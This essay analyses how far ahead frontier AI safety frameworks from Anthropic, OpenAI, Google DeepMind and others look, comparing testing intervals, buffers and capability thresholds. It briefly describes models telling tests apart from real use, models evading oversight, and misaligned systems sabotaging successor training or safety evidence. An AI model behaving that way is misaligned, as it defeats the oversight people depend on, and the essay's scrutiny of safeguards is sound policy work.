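# How far ahead frontier AI risk frameworks look

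## What it means for a safety framework to look ahead

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company describes which abilities would make its models dangerous, how it tests for them, and what it does when it finds them. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. By December 2025 twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

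Much of what the companies write in these policies is about models that nobody has built yet. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, explained why to governments in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He argued that general improvement is predictable because it follows the supply of computing power, but that it is very hard to predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a rocket boost. An AI company in that position wants its protections ready before the dangerous skill arrives, and some protections take a long time to build. So it matters whether a framework looks far enough ahead to leave time to build them.

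### If a model can do this, then we must do that

Companies handle the uncertainty with a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will delay development or release if they are not ready.

X is a capability threshold, a specified level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In the primer's main example, a model crosses the threshold when it can coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The novice has a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to work with. To cross the threshold, the model's advice must give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

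Y stands for the safeguards that reduce the risk from a capable model. In this example, they must do two things. They must reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice from the model. They must also make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can remove the model's refusals. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even store it.

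Both conditions are hard to meet. Developers combine several imperfect safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring use after release. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

The "if" is also hard to test, because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean handing novices a model and asking them to build a weapon. Testers use easier substitutes, such as difficult questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be close. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore suggests acting when tests show that a model is nearing the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed. Any warning a company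 gets from its tests comes from the gap between those two points.

Companies could base their thresholds on something other than a model's capabilities. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds set by the amount of computation used in training, and others set by the estimated probability and size of the harm. Computation is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and there is little past experience on which to base estimates of harm. Most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

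### Where the frameworks came from

The research group ARC Evals, now METR, outlined the idea of a safety framework and helped Anthropic write the first one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. That framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), took effect on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December with a similar structure. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk and to monitor how close their models were to those thresholds (archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Four more joined later. Amodei had called Anthropic's policy a prototype for regulation, and legislators treated it as one. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* names California's SB 53, New York's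 RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as rules that build on company frameworks. Illinois has since passed a law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Policies, rules and strategies

Several kinds of document now deal with future AI, and their authors want different things from them.

A company writes a safety framework to decide for itself whether to keep training a model, whether to release it, and what protections to use. The framework is useful only if it is specific enough to settle these decisions.

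Governments write rules and run testing programmes. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, but they choose their own thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later laws. It starts from the dilemma that legislators may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. A testing programme has a narrower aim still. The UK's AI Security Institute had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and it published the trends. Its report records what models could do, so readers should not expect a plan for the models of 2030.

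National AI strategies are plans for investment, research, skills, computing power and the use of AI across the economy. They often set targets five or ten years ahead, which is easy because a government can aim to lead the world in AI by 2035 without predicting what models will be able to do by then. A company that writes down how it will protect a model it expects in eighteen months has a harder task, because it has to guess at the model's abilities and then pay for the protection. Comparing the two by counting years would make the vaguer document look more forward-looking.

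### Three measures of look-ahead

Look-ahead, in the sense used from here on, is how far beyond present models a framework makes usable preparations. It has three measures.

The review interval is the longest time a document allows between one scheduled test, report or revision and the next, and it can be read directly from the text. A short interval is good, but it measures how often a developer checks for risks more than how far ahead it looks. Frequent reviews can still cover only near-term risks.

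Threshold distance is how far the highest threshold with specified safeguards lies beyond what current models can do. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR surveyed includes a "Critical" level of ability, but it has no safeguards for that level, only an instruction to halt development until the company has specified some. Halting is a response, but it doesn't prepare the company to handle such a model, so the Critical level doesn't count towards threshold distance. The measure has no natural unit, so people usually count levels, though one company's level may be a much larger step than another's.

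Lead time runs from the first warning that a model may reach a threshold to the moment it does, or to the moment the company releases the model. In 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast risks so that it could "develop lead times on safety and security measures". The end point depends on the safeguard. Filters against misuse by customers must work by the day of release, but protection against theft must work earlier, as soon as the dangerous model exists on the company's computers.

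A framework can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, two hypothetical companies might each need eight months to build the safeguards for their next threshold.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Review interval | 1 month | 12 months |
| Threshold distance | 1 level | 2 levels |
| Lead time, as it turned out | 2 months | 10 months |
| Time to build the safeguards | 8 months | 8 months |

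Company A tests its model every month, and in March a test shows the model nearing the threshold. The model crosses it in May, but the safeguards aren't ready until November. Company B reviews its models only once a year, but its review happens to fall just as the first signs appear, ten months before a model crosses the threshold, and its safeguards are ready two months before the crossing. Company B was lucky, because if the signs had appeared the day after a review, the next review would have come two months after the model crossed.

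### When look-ahead is long enough

As the example shows, a framework looks far enough ahead if its lead time is at least as long as the time needed to build the safeguards. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, put nearly the same rule into its own policy, writing that the required protections "must be achieved before the capability threshold is reached" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

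A little arithmetic connects the test to the review interval. Suppose a company sets its alarm some way below the dangerous level, and that at the current pace models take M months to get from the alarm to the danger. The company tests every R months and needs B months to build its safeguards. In the worst case a model passes the alarm point the day after a test. The company finds out R months later and has M − R months left. It can be sure of being ready only if

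M − R ≥ B, or equivalently M ≥ R + B.

The company has a margin of six months, but with tests every three months and eight months of building, it needs eleven. Monthly testing would reduce the requirement to nine months, which is still more than it has. More frequent testing can recover only the time lost between tests. The margin itself shrinks when progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, six months become three, and a company that tests quarterly may get no warning at all.

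One way a company can still be ready after a late warning is to start building safeguards before the warning comes, so that B covers only the remaining work. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic's security and testing teams had greatly increased hiring to have "a reasonable chance" of finishing the next level's safeguards in time. Threshold distance is useful in practice because engineers can hardly start on protections that nobody has specified.

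The company can also gain lead time by pausing for as many months as it is prepared to wait, so a company that really would pause could manage with rather poor foresight. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting release in nine, but companies may not act on them. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but they had already thought an actual pause unlikely. If they were right, companies have to rely almost entirely on early warning.

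The longest look-ahead is not necessarily the best. Anthropic declined in 2023 to define all its future safety levels because the definitions "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". Safeguards designed for the wrong danger waste money and attention. To meet the test, a framework only has to look far enough ahead to leave enough time to prepare, which may be much less far than a company could try to look.

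Lead time is hard to determine in practice because it is often unclear when a model crosses a threshold. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the safeguards on new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, though nobody had shown that they would. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The lead time would then be zero or negative, even if the schedule had looked good.

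### What the evidence can show

The texts of policies, laws and strategies are the easiest evidence to get. A reader can compare review intervals to the day and count the levels that have safeguards attached. But a company's policy is a promise that the company can revise. In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic went from specifying safeguards two levels beyond its current models to specifying them one level beyond. A law is more binding, but if it lets developers choose the thresholds, they can still set them low or high.

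Lead time can be measured only in cases where a model reached a threshold and the dates of the warning, the release and the safeguards are known. These cases are the most direct evidence on the adequacy test, but there are few of them, and the dates usually come from the company involved. Each case also shows only what happened once. A company that was ready for a model with dangerous biological knowledge may be unready for one that breaks into computer networks. Government testers help to fill the gaps by giving many models the same tasks. Their results show how fast models are improving, which gives an idea of how quickly a margin runs out.

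Forecasts show what people expected at the time, which we need to know to judge a late safeguard fairly. If nearly every forecaster expected an ability to take five years and it arrived in one, a company that was unprepared made the same mistake as most forecasters. If the company had seen good forecasts and ignored them, the mistake was its own. An accurate forecast does not show that anyone prepared for what it predicted.

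## How often companies test their models and revise their policies

A safety framework can contain several review intervals. A company may promise to test its models and publish the results every few months, and to review the framework itself once a year. It may also tie any of these to an event, such as the release of a new model. This makes the schedule harder to judge, because a rule to test before each release doesn't limit the time between tests.

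### Anthropic's first schedule

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's 2023 policy required it to run its full tests when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last round, or after three months.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it by performance. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training computation, its effective compute has grown fourfold, whether the gain came from more chips or better algorithms. Developers also improve models after the main training run by fine-tuning them on chosen examples, finding better prompts and connecting them to software tools. Anthropic had no measure for those gains, so it used the number of months elapsed instead.

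The 2023 policy also contained a scaling buffer, which required tests to flag a model while its effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. If a model passes that point just after a test, its effective compute will at most quadruple before the next one, which leaves at least a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, below the dangerous level.

### How long a sixfold buffer lasts

To turn the buffer into months, we need to know how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by gᵗ in t years. A buffer of size K runs out when gᵗ = K, which gives

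t = ln K / ln g.

A footnote in Anthropic's 2026 policy explains what it would mean for progress to double. In its illustrative example, developers triple both the computation they use and the efficiency of their algorithms over a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts ln 6 / ln 9 = 0.82 years, or about 9.8 months. If progress doubles, so that one year brings what two years used to bring, annual growth becomes 9 × 9 = 81-fold and the buffer lasts 4.9 months.

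The table shows how much of the buffer remains in the worst case, when a model passes the alarm point the day after a test.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Sixfold buffer lasts | Left with tests every 3 months | Left with tests every 6 months | Left with tests every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9.8 months | 6.8 months | 3.8 months | None: test comes 2.2 months too late |
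| 81-fold | 4.9 months | 1.9 months | None: test comes 1.1 months too late | None: test comes 7.1 months too late |

A sixfold buffer is large enough for yearly testing only if effective compute grows less than sixfold a year, and for testing every six months only if it grows less than 36-fold a year. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute triples in six months, so a company that tests twice a year still catches the model inside the buffer. If the company tests only once a year, the model passes the dangerous level before the next test. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, and testing twice a year would also be too infrequent.

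Anthropic's fourfold rule copes better with a sudden acceleration, because the timing of its tests depends on the pace of progress. At 81-fold growth, it would require a test after 3.8 months, about a month before the buffer ran out. The company would have little time to build anything, but it would at least know that the buffer was nearly gone.

Testing takes up some of the time left for building safeguards. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish each round of tests, and the decision that followed, within about a month. With tests every six months and ninefold growth, that would leave 2.8 months.

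All of this assumes that abilities improve smoothly and that testers can place the alarm a factor of six below the danger. Anthropic found it could not be confident of placing the alarm there.

### The missed deadline and the end of the buffer

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed where it had fallen short. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out everything a model can do. Some of its tests had lacked basic such techniques, like prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

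The three days matter mainly because of the reason for them. Anthropic had found that quarterly rounds pushed its teams to test often when they should have been making the tests more thorough, so it lengthened the interval to six months. The formula above suggests that more thorough tests could be worth the longer wait. If a hurried test underrates a model by a factor of two in effective compute, the mistake shortens the buffer by 3.8 months at ninefold annual growth, which is more than the three months Anthropic added to the interval. The change also made the company's own deadline easier to meet.

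A more serious problem was that, in one domain, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It wrote that "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. To set the warning threshold correctly, testers would have to know what today's score implies about a model with six times the effective compute, and they had no dependable way to work that out. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

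The new version of the policy, published the same month, doubled the maximum calendar time between tests and dropped the sixfold figure, which would have let an outsider check whether the longer gap was safe. I don't think Anthropic had a much better option than dropping the figure, since a precise margin that nobody can measure gives false comfort. But the calculation above now shows only what a sixfold buffer would have done, because Anthropic has not promised one since October 2024.

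Anthropic dropped the buffer and instead required its staff to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in the techniques people apply after training. Staff also had to forecast, informally, how models would score by the next round of tests. Anthropic hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them in judging risk.

Under the 2025 policy, if a model fell just short of a threshold, the officer responsible for the policy could, but did not have to, limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were in place. This is a sensible way to gain lead time, because it slows development when a model is known to be close to a threshold.

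### From testing deadlines to published reports

Since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its main deadline has been for publishing a Risk Report, which it now does every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, and any model in internal use that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. The report must include test results for each of these models, but the three-to-six-month interval does not apply to the tests themselves.

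Since July 2026, a report may describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication. With reports six months apart, the position in the latest report could be about seven months old by the time the next one appears.

Anthropic has promised updates between reports to cover changes that happen before the next report is due. It will publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It will also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from automated AI research or from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

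This is better for outsiders in one way, because they get a regular account of the risks and the company's reasoning. But it is harder than before to say how long a model could go untested.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind test around releases

OpenAI said it revised its 2023 framework partly because of how quickly it was releasing models. By April 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, let it improve its products with less new training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore relies on automated tests that staff can repeat for every release, with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts, to check them. The company also prioritised continuous attempts to break its own safeguards over the safety drills in its earlier framework.

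A fairly broad range of events triggers testing. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only staff will use it. It also tests after a major change in how people can use an existing model, or when a small update is unexpectedly capable. None of these rules sets a maximum time between tests.

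That is good enough for filters against misuse, but less good for protection against theft, which has to be ready before release. OpenAI tests a model during development only if it forecasts that the model could already pose a severe risk at that stage. If the forecast missed such a risk, OpenAI would not discover it until shortly before release.

OpenAI has a rule that it will begin work on safeguards if a system appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. This helps with lead time regardless of the testing schedule.

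OpenAI has since added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company will assess the framework at least every 12 months, and every six months it will decide whether to update the published risk report on its most capable models. It need not update the report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The second exemption depends on a plan, so a delayed release could leave an old report in place for longer than OpenAI intended.

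The six-month check also concerns a document and does not require new tests. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, such as when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed.

Google DeepMind's schedule resembles OpenAI's. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it externally. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. To check, staff typically compare versions after each round of post-training, using general benchmarks and sometimes lighter forms of the tests for dangerous abilities.

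Google builds in a buffer by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its dangerous levels, to catch a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. Anthropic once used its sixfold margin for the same purpose. Google adds that it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if the pace of progress makes the buffer inadequate. That is the right response to the problem in the table, where doubling the pace of progress makes a safe six-month interval unsafe. But Google publishes neither the size of the buffer nor a maximum time between assessments, so nobody outside the company can tell when it should respond.

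Google may also raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company concludes that the model is still far from the dangerous level. Raising the threshold makes sense if the alarm was false, but if the company has misjudged the distance, the higher threshold delays the next warning.

### What the other companies promise

Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 address how often the company tests its models. The exceptions are Cohere's, xAI's and NVIDIA's. But in the passages METR quotes, only three companies name an interval in months. Anthropic's interval was still six months at the time. Microsoft screens its models at least every six months, as well as during training and before release, and examines them more deeply if the screening shows frontier abilities. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test its models quarterly.

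Naver also promises to test sooner if performance has risen sixfold. This would bring a test forward only if the sixfold rise came within three months, which would require growth of more than 6⁴, or 1,296-fold, a year. Even at the 81-fold rate, the quarterly test would come first.

The remaining companies tie testing or policy changes to events. Amazon tests during training, before release and before major updates. Meta starts testing at the first checkpoint, an early saved version of a model. Magic, which develops coding models, promised that once a model scores above 50 percent on a public programming benchmark, it will add a full set of tests for dangerous abilities to its policy before going much further. G42 presumes that its model is under a threshold if the model scores below an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely under that threshold.

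G42's rule is reasonable for a company that trails the leaders, since it can use their experience as an early warning. The rule doesn't help the leaders themselves, because they have nobody else's results to consult.

All twelve frameworks address updating, but seven give no interval in METR's excerpts. xAI, for example, only "intend[s] to publish updates". Microsoft discusses possible improvements every six months. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and G42 promise a yearly review. California law and the EU's code of practice now also call for yearly reviews by the developers they cover.

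A commitment to review a framework every year may not require a company to change it. In the September 2025 version that METR quotes, Google DeepMind wrote that its framework "will be updated at least once a year". In the April 2026 version, it used "reviewed" instead of "updated".

### How often the policies actually changed

The dates of publication show what the companies did with these promises.

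| Company and policy | Promised review of the policy | Published versions | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Continual updates, no fixed interval | Nine: 19 Sept 2023; 15 Oct 2024; 31 March and 14 May 2025; 24 Feb, 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 | 27 days to 13 months |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | At least once a year | Two: 18 Dec 2023; 15 April 2025 | 16 months |
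| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | At least once a year | Four: 17 May 2024; 4 Feb and 22 Sept 2025; 17 April 2026 | 7 to 9 months |

Google DeepMind has revised its policy well within the yearly interval it promised, and each gap between revisions was shorter than the one before. Anthropic, which promised no particular interval, has revised its policy most often, on average about every four months.

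OpenAI has been the slowest to revise its policy. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the Preparedness Framework to a new model, more than 16 months after the framework's second version came out. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI may still have kept its promise to "review and potentially update" the framework, since it could have held a review by April 2026 and left the text unchanged.

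Anthropic's average is misleading because most of its revisions were small. The first of two large ones, version 2.0 in October 2024, changed the testing schedule, dropped the buffer and reorganised the policy around separate thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic called the second, version 3.0 in February 2026, a comprehensive rewrite. Williams and Freund apply a stricter standard, under which the basic design changed once, after 29 months. They count required protections for each level of ability, and the commitment to pause without them, among the elements that lasted from the first version through version 2.2. Even if we count both large revisions, the first took Anthropic 13 months and the second another 16, about the same pace as OpenAI's.

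A company's description of a policy change can understate its importance. Anthropic described version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, as a set of minor clarifications. But that version added a new threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This may be more practical, but it allows the company to define the tests later.

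Version 2.2 changed only a footnote about security, but the change lowered the standard that Anthropic had to meet. The next level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people inside the company who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, and that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions.

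Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both reworked the definition of automated AI research, which Anthropic admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company was mostly repairing definitions it had written a few months earlier, which was useful but didn't extend the policy further into the future.

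Version numbers are also hard to compare between companies. Google DeepMind numbered its April 2026 text 3.1, like a minor revision, but the text introduced a new class of thresholds for risks below the severe level.

The number of revisions also doesn't measure whether a policy has become stronger, since a company could weaken its policy with each revision. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones.

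The count also doesn't show whether a revision came in time. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest level in the document. OpenAI was still revising the framework when it announced in September 2026 that a model had reached that level in cybersecurity.

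## Which capabilities company policies anticipate

A company can prepare early only for dangers it has already described, so the abilities it names in its framework limit how far ahead it can look. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all describe abilities that their models did not have when they wrote their frameworks, but they are much less specific about what they would do once a model has those abilities.

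OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI must protect a High model against theft during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. A Critical model needs full safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

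Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and sets them at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes Tracked levels from Google's alert thresholds, which only indicate that a model may be nearing a Critical level. A model at a Tracked level already needs a risk assessment and proportionate safeguards. Google has set two Tracked levels so far, one for weapons and one for models that could evade oversight.

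Anthropic has four thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned systems and one concerns automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk low, and the two lists often differ.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The companies' lower thresholds describe much the same danger. OpenAI's High level covers models that give meaningful help to novices with basic technical training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Google's Critical level covers models that help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected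 harm "at severe scale". Its Tracked level covers models that help the same people do significant rather than severe harm, and the GovAI analysis criticizes Google for not explaining where the line between the two falls.

OpenAI compares the help a model gives with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines like these are sensible because a company that compared each model only with the one before could take many small steps towards a dangerous ability without any of them looking dangerous.

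Here the companies wrote down safeguards before they needed them. Anthropic activated its third level of protections, ASL-3, in May 2025. These include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), rewards for people who find ways past them, and stronger security for the model's weights. OpenAI now applies its High safeguards, and Google also strengthened its protections in 2025.

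The policies differ more in their higher thresholds. Anthropic's concerns a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the threshold if it can take the specialist's place. Anthropic plans to respond by extending its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and sharing the most worrying routes to such a weapon with policymakers.

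That may not meet Anthropic's own standard. The company recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers could reliably get past a model's restrictions or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels set by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendation for the industry at its lower weapons threshold, but makes no such statement about the higher one.

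OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human help. For this and its other Critical levels, the 2025 text gave only an instruction to halt development and specified no safeguards. In September 2026, 17 months after writing the threshold, OpenAI said in the system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra that it was "beginning to prepare" for crossing it. It was developing four attack scenarios, and had brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for two days to help define the threats and choose tests.

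Google has no higher level for these weapons. A model that could help a state laboratory design a new pathogen would get the same rating as one that helps an amateur copy an existing pathogen, and Google would recommend the same security for both. Google justifies that security level by saying that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it, which is sound reasoning for amateurs but not for a state.

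OpenAI and Anthropic no longer set thresholds for nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI moved them to its "Research Categories", areas that it studies without setting a threshold, partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. Anthropic's thresholds covered them in 2025 but now mention only chemical and biological weapons. Google's thresholds still include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

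### Cyberattack

OpenAI has the most detailed thresholds for cyberattack. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
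- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets when a person gives it only a general goal.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. It had specified safeguards for High in advance, but for Critical it had only the instruction to halt. When it announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level, it had to work out protections for a model that already existed. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it needed a broader approach than its current framework. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached Critical.

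OpenAI also has no level above Critical, so its framework does not specify when a more capable successor to Astra would need stronger safeguards. Such a successor could be much more capable. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A model that solved all 226 challenges would be far more dangerous than Astra but would have the same rating.

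Google has a single Critical level for cyberattack and no Tracked level. A model reaches the Critical level if it gives attackers enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. The definition doesn't specify how much help is enough, or whether the model must work alone. Google recommends only moderate security for such a model, because it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage if the model is stolen.

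Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack. More than 15 months earlier, in March 2025, Anthropic had listed cyber operations among the abilities that needed investigation, and aimed to settle the threshold and safeguards in a later version. It reasonably argued for waiting because the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. Anthropic tests for these abilities and has planned work against misuse, but no level of hacking skill obliges it to do more.

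### Automated AI research

If models could do the work of AI researchers, every other dangerous ability might arrive sooner. Anthropic therefore treats automated research as a separate threshold, although it would not hurt anyone directly. The threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development, but Anthropic tests only for AI research, which is easier to assess and which it thinks suits models' current strengths.

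A model can cross the threshold in two ways. One is the substitution test, which is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times what those employees cost. If they cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would count.

The acceleration test concerns the pace of progress, and has several conditions:

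- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the normal rate, so that one year brings as much progress as two.
- The new rate is double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, computing power or general productivity.
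- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified how its threshold applies if human-led progress slows and AI tools make up the difference, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, even if progress were dramatically faster than it would have been without the tools, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. A company could therefore come to depend on its models for most of its progress without meeting the acceleration test. It would then cross the threshold only by meeting the substitution test, which requires the models to replace everyone.

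OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger acceleration. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research agent, or by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like that from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

The two companies measure progress differently, but Anthropic's illustrative figure of ninefold yearly growth in effective compute gives an idea of the gap. Doubling the pace would produce two years of growth in one, or 81-fold, while a fivefold pace would produce five years of growth in one, or about 59,000-fold (9⁵).

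OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator. Three months at that pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before OpenAI could confirm that the speed-up had lasted. Anthropic can act earlier because its test also covers expected acceleration.

OpenAI has a lower threshold, High, that should give it warning before a model reaches Critical. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. By this point OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical, but the only safeguard it requires is High-standard security. In September 2026 Astra solved 78 percent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI said this was below the score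 that would indicate High.

Google sets two Critical levels for automated AI research. The lower one applies when people have used a model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and the higher one applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google recommends RAND's third security level for the lower Critical level and RAND's fourth for the higher. Of the three companies, only Google recommends a security level for each of two steps in automated research.

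Anthropic used to have two steps as well. Its 2025 policy had a lower threshold for a model that could do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Version 3.4 of the policy has no such threshold, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

### Misaligned or uncontrolled systems

A misaligned model is dangerous only if it also has the ability and the opportunity to do harm, so Anthropic's threshold depends on both a model's abilities and how people use it. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. Anthropic worries that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, it expects this risk to matter most inside AI companies, where a model could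 interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

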